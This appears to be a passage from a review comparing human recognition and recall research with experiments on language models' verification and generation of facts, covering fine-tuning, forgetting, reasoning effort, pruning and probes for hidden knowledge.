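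Tulving and Watkins reported the opposite in 1977, when they found the usual failure with words that have a single dictionary meaning, such as "cactus" and "handshake". Muter replied that people know more than one kind of cactus and of handshake. Supporters of Tulving could say that the cue for a unique name adds nothing useful to the name itself. Muter found this unsatisfying because it doesn't explain why "founder of existentialism" should never help with Kierkegaard when "author of *The Last of the Mohicans*" helps with Cooper. Both sides accept that "Cooper" alone can call up the wrong memory, but they disagree about whether that memory is a separate concept or only a poor match.

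Muter asked people whether "Cooper" was the name of someone famous. To test verification in models, researchers usually ask something more like "Did James Fenimore Cooper write *The Last of the Mohicans*?", where the description makes clear which Cooper is meant. Muter's kind of recognition failure should therefore be rare in a model that gets the whole question, and more likely in one that has to judge a bare name.

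### Familiarity and false recognition

People also make the opposite mistake and recognize words they never saw. The standard demonstration uses a Deese–Roediger–McDermott list. People study words such as *thread, pin, eye, sewing*, which are all related to "needle", but "needle" is not on the list. Later, they often recall or recognize "needle" as one of the words they studied.

Familiarity offers a simple explanation. Each word on the list brings needles slightly to mind, so "needle" feels recent when it appears in the test. Someone relying on familiarity cannot tell this feeling from the one a studied word produces. Recollection should help, because a person who remembers the moment "thread" appeared can notice that they have no such memory for "needle".

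The evidence for separating the two processes comes partly from timing. Yonelinas and colleagues report that a short deadline harms relational recognition, such as judging which of two lists an item came from, more than recognition of single items. Over short delays, people lose recognition of single items faster than relational recognition. These results imply that people who must answer quickly will depend more on familiarity, and that their accuracy will suffer most when the distractors are familiar too.

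But familiarity can't fully explain the false memories. Roediger and Tekin (2020), in a reassessment of Tulving's work on recognition, discuss the high rates at which people claim to *remember* the absent word, not just to know that it was there, so a vivid sense of recollection can also be false. They also report three experiments in which, when people failed to recognize something they had recently studied, they rejected it with high confidence 15 to 20 per cent of the time. Even so, they found that high confidence generally goes with high accuracy in ordinary recognition tests.

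The absent word in these lists is an extreme case of a hard distractor. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) cite Bernbach (1967) for the finding that a recognition test gets harder as the distractors become more similar to the target. They add that difficulty depends on how similar the items seem to the person taking the test. This similarity probably has several dimensions and may differ from what the experimenter sees. In a study of short-term memory, Connor and Hoyer found that similarity in sound predicted people's accuracy and confidence, while similarity in appearance did not. This was true of recall as well as recognition, so similar items can also interfere when nobody shows them to the person.

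The formula for a two-option test shows roughly how hard the distractors must be to erase recognition's advantage over recall. Standing's students recalled 12 per cent of the words they had seen. To bring their corrected recognition score down to 12 per cent, the distractors would have to be almost as strong on average as the studied words, within about 0.2 standard deviations. But in Tulving and Thomson's experiment people recalled 63 per cent with the help of good cues, and a distractor 1.3 standard deviations weaker than the target would be enough to bring corrected recognition down to 63 per cent. An experimenter can therefore put recognition above or below cued recall by choosing the distractors, without changing what anybody remembers.

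### The Tulving test on Mistral 7B

Chauvet (2024), in *Memory GAPS*, gave a language model a test that Tulving designed to compare recognition and recall directly. Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download, received a list of 48 common English words and then 32 test words: eight from the list, eight associates of listed words, eight that rhymed with listed words, and eight unrelated ones. In the recognition task, it had to say whether the test word was on the list. In the recall task, it had to name a listed word that the test word brought to mind, or answer "none". In the immediate version, every question included the whole list. In the delayed version, the list appeared only once, at the start of a chat, before the questions.

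The table compares the results with those of Tulving's human participants. Each cell gives the immediate percentage and then the delayed one.

| Test word | People: "it was on the list" | People: named a listed word | Mistral 7B: "it was on the list" | Mistral 7B: named a listed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the list | 78, 71 | 69, 60 | 100, 46 | 46, 0 |
| Associate | 15, 20 | 54, 37 | 0, 47 | 49, 40 |
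| Rhyme | 9, 15 | 20, 31 | 0, 50 | 18, 1 |
| Unrelated | 8, 18 | 4, 2 | 0, 41 | 8, 0 |

Tulving thought that naming a word takes better information from memory than finding it familiar. The human figures fit this rule. When the test word came from the list, so that both tasks had the same cue, people recognized more words than they recalled.

The model's perfect immediate recognition is unsurprising, since the list was part of the text it was processing. A person in the same position would be able to look at the list during the test. It is more surprising that the model named a listed word less than half the time when the test word was on the list.

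In the delayed version, the model said yes to 46 per cent of the listed words and to an average of 46 per cent of the others, so it could not tell them apart. Yet when given an associate as a cue, it still named a listed word 40 per cent of the time. This would be a strong case of recall without recognition if the model remembered the words, but it may have guessed them from the cues. Chauvet got some of the associates by asking the model for a word strongly associated with each listed one, and the rest were synonyms and antonyms. A model that had never seen the list might well answer "hot" when given "cold". The 40 per cent would be evidence of memory only if such a model scored much lower, and Chauvet gives no such comparison.

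Chauvet's own observations are consistent with this. In the delayed recall task, when the test word came from the list, the model mostly answered with sensible associates, whether or not they were listed. When he asked for the words by their position in the list, it gave words from some other list, and in one run they were all fruits. Chauvet suggests that associations from pretraining outweighed the list. He also considers whether the length of the text was a cause, or whether the wording of the two tasks led the model to process them differently. He can't separate these explanations with one small model and one set of 48 words, and he found an even smaller model's results too unreliable to use.

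### False recognition in GPT-4.1

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, tested seven effects from research on human memory, mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 but also on two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. In the false-memory test, the model received 120 words from eight lists of associated words, then judged one word at a time whether it had been on the lists. It accepted every studied word, both immediately and after some arithmetic problems. It also accepted 11.4 per cent of the words that the lists suggested but did not include, such as "needle", compared with 5.3 per cent of other unstudied words.

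Cao and colleagues call this highly consistent with the human effect. The direction is the same, but people often accept the absent word, while GPT-4.1 accepted fewer than one of the eight absent words in a typical run. The two smaller models accepted none. Those two always gave the same reply to the same prompt, so the researchers ran each only once per condition. We can't tell from three models with two different outcomes whether language models in general have such false memories.

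Cao and colleagues found better evidence for something like familiarity in their second kind of test, which uses facts that share parts. Psychologists call the number of studied facts that involve an item its fan. If the hippie is in the park and in the church, the fan of "hippie" is two. Cao and colleagues invented names for objects and locations so that the names could not have appeared in the model's training data, and gave the model 980 object–location pairs with fans from 1 to 20. The distractors were new combinations of the same objects and locations. The researchers repeated this five times with new names, for 9,800 judgements in total.

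GPT-4.1 accepted 97 per cent of the studied pairs at a fan of 1 and 99 per cent at a fan of 20. Over the same range, the share of distractors it accepted rose from 17 to 53 per cent. The researchers also looked at the probabilities behind the answers, using the score

*a* = log (P(old) / P(new)),

where P(old) and P(new) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two replies, so that a score above zero means "old". For studied pairs, the average score rose from 6.6 to 8.3, and for distractors it rose from −4.7 to about 0. The model hadn't lost the studied pairs. It had become less able to reject a new pair when both of its halves had appeared many times. This is what one would expect if the score adds up how well each part of a candidate matches everything in the list, without checking whether the parts appeared together.

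People show part of the same pattern. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, the share of distractors that people accepted rose from 9 per cent at a fan of 1 to 22 per cent at a fan of 4, while their acceptance of studied facts didn't consistently drop. In a 1977 experiment by Wickelgren and Corbett, the share of accepted distractors rose from 3 per cent at a fan of 1 to 7 per cent at a fan of 2, but acceptance of studied pairs also fell, from 98 to 90 per cent. Cao and colleagues caution that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism.

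Their tests can't show whether a model recalls what it fails to recognize. Even in the results labeled "recall", the model was answering yes or no to a candidate. As in Chauvet's experiment, the studied material was also in the text the model was processing, not in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model learned.

GPT-4.1 also became more willing to accept distractors as the test went on. Between the first 280 judgements and the last 280, the share of distractors it accepted rose from 13 to 65 per cent, and the share of studied pairs from 95.5 to 99 per cent. On Davidson and colleagues' measure, its acceptance bias grew from about 8 points to 64. Every earlier question stayed in the text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of making more judgements from the effect of a longer text. A single score for the whole test would have averaged its accurate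 judgements at the start with those at the end, when it accepted most distractors.

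## Watching a model learn, forget and revise a fact

Outsiders rarely know how often a particular fact appeared in a chatbot's training data, so tests of a finished model can't show how verification and generation depend on exposure. Researchers avoid this problem by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a small body of text. They can choose text that is new to the model, control how often it appears, and test the model as it learns.

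Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, fine-tuned 19 models, the largest with 13 billion weights, on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to be in their training data. Each model saw every sentence once, twice or three times, then took two tests named after their human counterparts. The recognition test, a form of verification, paired each studied sentence with a new one. The model passed if its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, was lower on the studied sentence. The recall test, a form of generation, gave the model the first half of a studied sentence and checked how closely its continuation matched the rest.

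After a single exposure, almost every model picked out the studied sentences with very high accuracy, even when the new sentence was a paraphrase or differed only by a synonym such as "duty" for "obligation". All the models beat the 88 per cent that Shepard's participants scored on sentences in 1967, although Shepard's sentences were shorter and simpler. But no model came close to completing the sentences perfectly after one exposure. The best models completed them very well after two, and most completed them almost perfectly after three.

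Reproducing a sentence exactly is a much harder test than showing a lower loss on it, because a model fails if it gets one token wrong, whereas the loss adds up small changes across all the tokens. If training makes each token of a 25-token sentence 10 per cent more probable, the whole sentence becomes about eleven times as probable (1.1 to the power of 25), but the most probable next token might still be the wrong one at several points.

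Orhan also tested how long the memories last. He took a model with 6 billion weights that had been trained on each blog sentence three times, and continued training it on sentences from news articles. Its ability to complete the blog sentences fell steeply within about 10 updates (adjustments of the weights), then declined slowly and was still above chance after 100,000. Verification held up much better. After about 10 updates, the model could no longer complete any of the strings of random words it had studied, but it could still tell them from new ones. Orhan compares the completion results with studies of people who learned Spanish at school, who forget a lot early on and then keep the rest for decades.

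### Verification comes first

Orhan tested whether a model could recognize a sentence it had seen, as a list experiment does, whereas Davidson and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions about a fact. They invented 150 facts, like the one about Hoibalbali, and wrote ten paraphrased sentences for each. They fine-tuned models from four families (Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.2), each in two sizes, roughly 3 to 4 billion and 11 to 14 billion weights.

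The models trained only on the sentences, not on the questions. After each pass, Davidson and colleagues asked for the name of the cure for the invented disease, then asked whether Hoibalbali was the cure and whether a wrong candidate was. They asked each true/false question in two forms, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, to counter any tendency to agree. They also asked questions such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. Accuracy on these hardly changed during training, so the models hadn't simply learned to accept any statement containing the new name.

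In all eight models, verification improved before generation. For a while the models could verify the facts well above chance but could produce almost none of the answers. The gap closed as both scores approached their maximum, and it closed faster in the larger models, but it never closed in the smaller Phi-4 model. The loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not notice the gap.

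In signal detection theory, a single memory strength that grows with training produces this order, so the order doesn't require two separate abilities. The table shows what a model would score at different strengths, measured by d′, if it verified answers using a threshold halfway between right and wrong answers and generated them by picking the strongest of a thousand possible answers.

| d′ | Balanced accuracy | After correcting for chance | Generated correctly |
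|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 38% | 2% |
| 2 | 84% | 68% | 12% |
| 3 | 93% | 87% | 41% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 76% |

As d′ increases down the table, verification becomes good when generation has barely begun to improve. Forgetting would move the model back up the table. If d′ falls from 4 to 2, generation loses 64 points but corrected verification loses only 27.

Davidson and colleagues found this second pattern when they continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. As in Orhan's experiment, the new training damaged generation far more than verification. Generation of the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined more gradually and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models and in those that had trained on the invented facts for longer. The loss on the original sentences rose as generation collapsed and kept rising after verification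 had levelled off.

These facts were unusually easy to learn, because each came in ten short sentences that stated it outright. The models also learned them during fine-tuning, after pretraining. Orhan got similar results with a model that had done only a tiny part of the usual pretraining, which is some evidence that the pattern is not limited to fully pretrained models.

### Accepting the old answer and the new one

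To see what happens when a fact changes, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in all ten sentences about it and continued training on the rewritten versions. The models soon gave the new answer to the open question and almost stopped giving the old one. But when asked whether an answer was correct, they still answered yes for the old one as well as the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

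Training on a sentence that gives a new cure for Blue Striped Axzazari makes the new name more probable at that point in the text. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so the old name must become less probable there, and the model stops producing it. The reply to "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" depends on the probabilities of "true" and "false" after a different text, one that contains the old name. None of the rewritten sentences mentions Hoibalbali, so training on them can change that reply only as a side effect.

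Real news also often reports a new fact without saying that it replaces an old one. An article about a company's new chief executive, for example, may never say that the previous one has left. The model's replies about some of the invented facts could be defended, since a disease can have two cures, but this defence fails for questions that allow only one answer, such as who currently holds an office.

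People have a similar problem with familiarity. Someone whose friend has changed phone numbers may dial the new number without hesitation and still find the old one familiar. Familiarity alone doesn't tell them which number is current, but they may recollect the friend mentioning the change. The invented sentences had no dates and described no change, so the model had no such information to retrieve.

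A single memory strength could also explain this result. When generating, the model gives the strongest answer, so the new one only has to be stronger than the old one. In a true/false test, the model judges each answer separately, and both can exceed the threshold for "true". If this explanation is right, a model that had to choose between the two answers would pick the new one. Davidson and colleagues used true/false questions, which can't show which answer the model would choose.

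The models also reasoned before they judged, so a model that first produced its own answer would have come up with the new cure and had a reason to doubt the old one. The models accepted both, which suggests that they often don't verify answers this way or don't treat the two as conflicting.

### Share prices, basketball and the lottery

Davidson and colleagues could not control what GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, then the flagship models of OpenAI and Google, had seen in training, so they compared facts that the web covers to different degrees. The facts were closing values of the S&P 500 (an index of American share prices), professional basketball scores and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The wrong candidates were close to the right ones. For example, false index values were within 2 per cent of the true values, and false basketball scores were off by 1 to 10 points.

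The models could neither produce nor verify the answer for the oldest and least covered events. For better covered events they could verify the answer but often not produce it, and for the best covered they could do both. Share prices reached this last stage earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it. The invented facts went through the same stages in the same order, but the evidence here is weaker because nobody counted how often each fact appeared in training. The questions also differ in difficulty, since a lottery answer is correct only if all six numbers are right.

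Davidson and colleagues use basketball games from around 2013 to show what the gap could mean for users. Alice and Bob disagree about a score, and Alice is right. GPT-5.4, as we have seen, produces the right score half the time, accepts 80 per cent of true scores and rejects 88 per cent of false ones. If it judges each person's score separately, the possible outcomes are:

- It accepts only Alice's score: 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4 per cent.
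- It accepts only Bob's: 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4 per cent.
- It accepts both: 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6 per cent.
- It rejects both: 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6 per cent.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the two judgements are independent. Without that assumption, Alice could win anywhere from 68 to 80 per cent of the time and Bob from 0 to 12 per cent. If the model misjudges both scores in the games it remembers badly, Bob wins more than 2.4 per cent of the time. If it accepts almost any score for certain games, he wins less often and more disputes end with both scores accepted.

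Different models' errors are not independent. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, a mid-sized Google model, both accepted the same false basketball score 17 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as expected from their separate error rates. Asking a second model is therefore a weaker check than it seems.

Asking for the score is also a harder test than asking about the two candidates, because a guess between two candidates is right half the time. Someone who knew half the scores and guessed between Alice and Bob for the rest would side with Alice 75 per cent of the time. If GPT-5.4 chose at random whenever it accepted both or neither, it would side with her 84 per cent of the time. Correcting that figure for chance gives 68 per cent, against 50 per cent for recall, which is the 18-point verification advantage found earlier. Combining the margins of error that Davidson and colleagues report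 puts the advantage between roughly 8 and 28 points.

### Averages and acceptance bias

The advantage largely disappears when averaged over share prices, basketball and the lottery. The table gives these averages for three sizes of each model, at the "low" reasoning setting. The last column corrects for chance as before.

| Model | Generated correctly | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates rejected | Verification, corrected |
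|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | −22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 34% |

In every model except Nano, corrected verification is within 5 points of generation. We would expect this if a model remembers most of these facts either perfectly or not at all, because correcting for guesses then gives the same score as the open question. The basketball games from around 2013 would be among the facts it remembers only partly.

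Nano's scores are odd, because a model that answered at random would average 50 per cent in both verification columns. This may be because a judgement counts only when the model answers both opposite phrasings correctly. If so, guessing would earn 25 per cent, the correction for guessing would be too large for all six models, and verification would be ahead of generation after all. However, Davidson and colleagues treat 50 per cent as chance.

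They report that distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap between generation and verification. Before correction for guessing, the gap is 28 points for GPT-5.4 and 39 for Nano, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31 for Flash Lite. Most of this widening comes from the different chance levels, since generation can fall to zero while guessing keeps verification near 50 per cent. After correction, the gap doesn't widen in either family. The distilled models are also smaller, so the comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

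The same table shows how readily the models accept what a user proposes. GPT-5.4 accepts correct candidates 18 points more often than it rejects incorrect ones, and its smaller versions have about the same bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro has practically none, but the bias is 14 points in Flash and 22 in Flash Lite. In the smaller Gemini models, most of the loss in verification therefore comes from accepting false statements, and rejecting those matters most to someone checking a rumour.

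Some judgements didn't rest on memory. When asked about a 2002 lottery draw, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that it couldn't look up the numbers but that statements in prompts like this one usually match the records, so it accepted the numbers. In another case it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably made up to test it. Both times it was guessing how often people who ask such questions are wrong, which is α in verification utility.

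The bias toward accepting also appears when a statement is true of a different date. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song held a certain position in a certain week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American chart of popular songs. Some of the wrong candidates were random songs from the top ten, and others had held that position a few weeks earlier or later. The odds of rejecting a wrong song were lower for songs from neighbouring weeks than for random ones, by about 42 per cent for GPT-5.4 and about 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The effect was strongest for songs one week away. GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted songs from earlier weeks more often than songs from later ones.

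Davidson and colleagues see this as a trace of the multi-verse state. But a song that was third last week will always have been third that week, so its old chart position isn't outdated in the way that an old phone number is. The models seem to have kept the link between the song and the position and lost part of the link to the date. People make the same kind of mistake when they recognize a word but can't say which of two lists it was on.

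### Does more reasoning help?

Davidson and colleagues also raised the reasoning setting from low to medium, which lets a model write more before it answers. No model's share of correct generated answers changed by more than a point. Balanced accuracy in verification rose by 1 to 4 points in five of the six models and fell in Flash Lite. OpenAI's models became much more inclined to accept candidates. The acceptance bias rose from 18 to 29 points in GPT-5.4 and from 18 to 49 in Mini, which accepted more right candidates and more wrong ones. Flash Lite's bias vanished, mostly because the model accepted fewer right candidates.

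Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains from thinking on Wikipedia facts. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of the facts without thinking, but only 11 to 12 per cent with it. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the model had encoded but didn't know without it.

These results are compatible if the first stretch of reasoning brings most of the benefit. Calderon and colleagues compared no thinking with the default amount, while Davidson and colleagues compared a little with more. An experiment by Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, supports this explanation. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 checked, simple factual questions. The model's accuracy was 21 per cent with reasoning switched off, 26 per cent with its reasoning replaced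 by filler (the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length), and 28 per cent with real reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length itself mattered. But the benefit of filler stopped growing at around 2,000 tokens, and longer filler did worse.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra tokens for further computation, regardless of their content, but they found that the content matters too. The model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its earlier reasoning, except any that gave the answer away. It answered correctly with these facts but not with filler of the same length. Such lists also helped more than filler over the whole set of questions. Gekhman and colleagues compare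 this to priming in people, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to retrieve.

Priming may explain part of the disagreement. Recalling related facts about a band, such as its members, city and albums, may lead a model to the answer, but few facts could lead it to the winning lottery numbers on a particular day in 2006. Thinking also helps much less when a fact isn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues found that it then recovered only 5 to 20 per cent of the missing facts, and many old lottery draws are probably not encoded at all. The models already do well on recent share prices, so there is little room for improvement. An average over all three subjects could therefore hide a gain on basketball scores.

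Reasoning can also do harm. Gekhman and colleagues used a second model with web search to check the facts that the model stated while reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41 per cent of the answers were right when all the stated facts were true, and 26 per cent when at least one was false. This is partly because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answers, but a smaller difference remained when they compared attempts at the same question. More reasoning gives a model more chances to state something false, which could cancel some of the benefit of going from low to medium reasoning.

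Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model usually answers all four open questions about it correctly, including two that ask for the fact in reverse. If a model passes each question 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it is counted as knowing 66 per cent of the facts. At 97 per cent per question, that rises to 89 per cent, so a 7-point gain per question becomes a 23-point gain in facts known. Scoring can't explain the whole gain from thinking, however, because thinking raised GPT-5's recall of encoded facts by 12 points even on questions in the original direction.

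The difference in starting point seems the most likely explanation, because it would produce both results even if the facts and the scoring were the same. Running the basketball questions on GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off would test this. If generation then fell well below 50 per cent, low reasoning effort would already have produced most of the gain.

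## Answers a model knows but does not produce

According to the two-stage theory, a person who recognizes an answer that they can't recall has failed to find it in their search but would judge it correctly. Researchers can study a failed search more closely in a language model than in a person, because they can read the probability the model gave the right answer, ask it the same question a thousand times, or examine its internal computations. In one such experiment, researchers damage a model and test which abilities remain. In another, researchers compare the outputs of intact models with their internal computations.

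### Removing half the weights

Developers often prune a model, setting some of its weights to zero, to make it cheaper to run. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion weights. Their main method, WANDA, chooses weights to remove by their size and by the signals that reach them while the model processes sample text, and it doesn't retrain the model afterwards. They asked questions in nine languages because pruning harms performance in some languages far more than in others. Accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

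They put the same 200 questions per language to the model in three formats, before and after pruning:

- **Open generation.** The model writes an answer with no candidates in view, always taking the most probable next token.
- **Candidate-shown generation.** The prompt lists the right answer and three distractors, and the model writes out its answer.
- **Option scoring.** The model writes nothing, and the most probable of the four options counts as its choice.

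They then picked out the questions that the unpruned model had got right in both open generation and option scoring. After pruning, the model no longer produced the answer to some of these questions, but option scoring still selected it. These recognition-only errors occurred on 12 per cent of the questions in English, 34 per cent in Russian, 35 per cent in Arabic, 39 per cent in Swahili and 50 per cent in Bengali. Pruning rarely made the model fail a question in both formats.

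To find out how far the right answer had fallen, Wen and colleagues ranked all 151,936 tokens in the model's vocabulary by their probability of starting the answer. In the recognition-only errors, the right first token had a median rank of 3.5. For example, asked when the Azores were discovered, the unpruned model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century", with the first token of the right answer ranked third. On questions the model had failed before pruning, the median rank was 17.

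This example also shows a weakness in the scoring. The year 1427 is in the 15th century, so the pruned model's answer is vague but not false. Open answers are scored by comparing their wording with the reference answer's, while option scoring can't penalise a change of wording. Some recognition-only errors may therefore be acceptable answers that are worded differently. When the researchers added one worked example to the prompt, the accuracy lost to pruning shrank from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. They acknowledge that the example may have helped by showing the expected style of answer.

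Wen and colleagues also looked for the lost answers by sampling ten answers to each question without showing any options. Pruning lowered the accuracy of the single most probable answer from 46.9 to 37.8 per cent, but the share of questions with at least one right answer among the ten fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 per cent. This is good evidence that the pruned model could still produce most of the lost answers, although someone would have to pick the right one out of ten. Ten attempts recovered 59 per cent of the pruned model's failures in Swahili but only 12 per cent in Bengali. Bengali also had the most recognition-only errors, so pruning can apparently make an answer hard to generate while leaving it easy to select.

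### Lost search or lost strength

The formats start at different accuracies, so Wen and colleagues divided each drop by the format's starting accuracy above chance. Option scoring, for instance, fell from 90.0 to 86.8 per cent, a loss of 3.2 of its 65 points above chance, or about 0.05.

| Format | Average normalized drop |
|---|---|
| Open generation | 0.21 |
| Candidate-shown generation | 0.10 |
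| Option scoring | 0.05 |

In the two-stage theory, recall is *s* × *j*, where *s* is the success of the search and *j* that of the judgement. If option scoring measures *j*, the pruned model kept 95 per cent of its judgement and 79 per cent of its recall, so it kept 0.79/0.95, or 83 per cent, of its search. But the model lost twice as much on the candidate-shown format as on option scoring, and neither needs a search. Pruning must therefore also have damaged the model's ability to write the answer out, so the true loss of search is probably smaller than 17 per cent.

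A single memory strength explains the figures about as well. With four options, scores of 90.0 and 86.8 per cent imply that this strength, measured as d′, fell from about 2.45 to 2.24. If answering an open question means choosing the right answer over roughly 110 rivals, which fits the unpruned score of 46.9 per cent, the same fall in d′ would reduce open accuracy to about 39 per cent, compared with the observed 37.8. The match is rough, because the open scores come from half of the questions and all these figures are averages over nine languages. Still, most of the difference between the formats could come from a small loss of strength that has a larger effect when there are more rival answers. Wen and colleagues describe the answer as demoted but not erased, which fits either explanation.

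### What the options add

A list of options might help a model simply by showing what kind of answer to give. Wen and colleagues tested this by changing the list. The model got 46.9 per cent right with no list, 42.2 per cent with only the three distractors, 32.1 per cent with four unrelated candidates and 75.8 per cent with the distractors and the right answer. The list therefore helped only when it contained the answer. Wen and colleagues don't state whether they used the pruned model here, but the unpruned model also scored 46.9 per cent on open questions, which suggests they used the unpruned one.

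Guessing doesn't account for the whole gain. Correcting 75.8 per cent for chance gives 68 per cent, a verification advantage of 21 points.

However, a model could do well by choosing whichever option it had just seen in the prompt, much as people in a list experiment judge whether a word was on the list. In all three formats the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so the model did not have to remember the fact. The distractors were answers to other questions, and few of them are likely to have appeared in the passage. Wen and colleagues also tried harder distractors, using the answers to other questions that were closest in spelling to the right one. Accuracy before pruning fell from 90.0 to 85.0 per cent, and the share of recognition-only errors stayed about the same (26.5 per cent, against 27.2). These distractors don't rule out the shortcut, because they were still answers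 to other questions. Distractors taken from the passage itself, such as other dates in the one about the Azores, would be a better test.

The same pattern appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions. The share of recognition-only errors was 28.1 per cent in Qwen3-8B, 38.7 per cent in Mistral 7B and 49.6 per cent in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. In Qwen3 models with fewer than 8 billion weights, however, pruning harmed option scoring at least as much as open answers. Under the two-stage theory, recall and recognition would fall by the same proportion if only the judgement had weakened, since a fall in *j* reduces both alike. Wen and colleagues hypothesise that larger models store information more redundantly. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-mini is smaller than Qwen3-8B and had a larger share of recognition-only errors.

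An earlier study of compressed models could not have found this gap because it used only multiple-choice tasks. In *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023) tested whether compression erases knowledge or displaces it. They compressed the 7-billion-weight Llama model to three bits per weight, then trained short prompts to recover its performance. The best prompts raised average accuracy on nine tasks from 57.6 to 58.8 per cent, slightly more than training extra weights did. The researchers concluded that compression had mostly displaced the knowledge, but a gain of about one point is weak evidence for that. The prompts were also trained on about 41 million tokens of text, so they may have added knowledge that the compressed model lacked.

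### Ranking a thousand answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for unproduced answers in intact models, with no passage in the prompt. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Given a method for scoring candidates,

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

K is in effect the average score on all the two-option questions that can be built from the candidates. Like any forced-choice score, it needs no threshold. The stricter score K* is 1 if K is 1, meaning that every right answer outscores every wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

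K measures external or internal knowledge, depending on the scoring method. External methods use only the model's token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of generating the candidate answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "correct" when asked whether the candidate is right. To measure internal knowledge, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether an answer is right from the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. If the probe gives a higher K than every external method, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

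The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each, which asked for the spouse of a person, the manufacturer of a product, the record label of a musician or the author of a book. For each question, they collected the model's most probable answer and 1,000 randomly sampled ones, and another model judged whether each was correct. The reference answer was missing for 64 per cent of the questions, so they added it by hand.

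One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows Gemma 2's scores for six candidate answers, two of which are correct.

| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Probability of replying "correct" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
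| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probe scores the right answer higher in all eight, but it gives even "Volvo Buses" a score below one half. A verifier that accepted only candidates scoring above one half would have rejected all six.

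The probe achieved a higher K than every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40 per cent higher than the external score, with the gap ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. Asking the model to check the candidate answer was always the best external method, so these models were also better at verifying answers than at generating them.

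For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. In 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. The figure fell to 7.2 per cent under a stricter test, which also required that no other right answer had come up and that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1 per cent. An answer with a probability of only 0.3 per cent would appear at least once in 1,000 attempts about 95 per cent of the time, so most of these answers probably had an even lower probability.

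In the two-stage theory, the search fails in these cases but the judgement still works. They make up about one in six of the failures (9 out of 56). In the rest, the probe didn't put the right answer first even when the researchers supplied it. When the probe chose among the model's own answers, it was right on 23.7 per cent of the questions, and adding the missing reference answers raised this to 32.0 per cent. Taking 0.32 as *j* and 0.237 as recall gives an *s* of about 0.74. This means the search found about three quarters of the answers that the judgement would have picked, and most of the errors came from the judgement.

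Reasoning first may also make the unproduced answers easier to reach. In the later study of reasoning, Gekhman and colleagues measured the share of questions for which at least one of up to 100 attempts was right. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled this share at some numbers of attempts. The benefit often grew with the number of attempts, which suggests that reasoning made some very unlikely answers reachable.

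### Could the probe be adding the knowledge?

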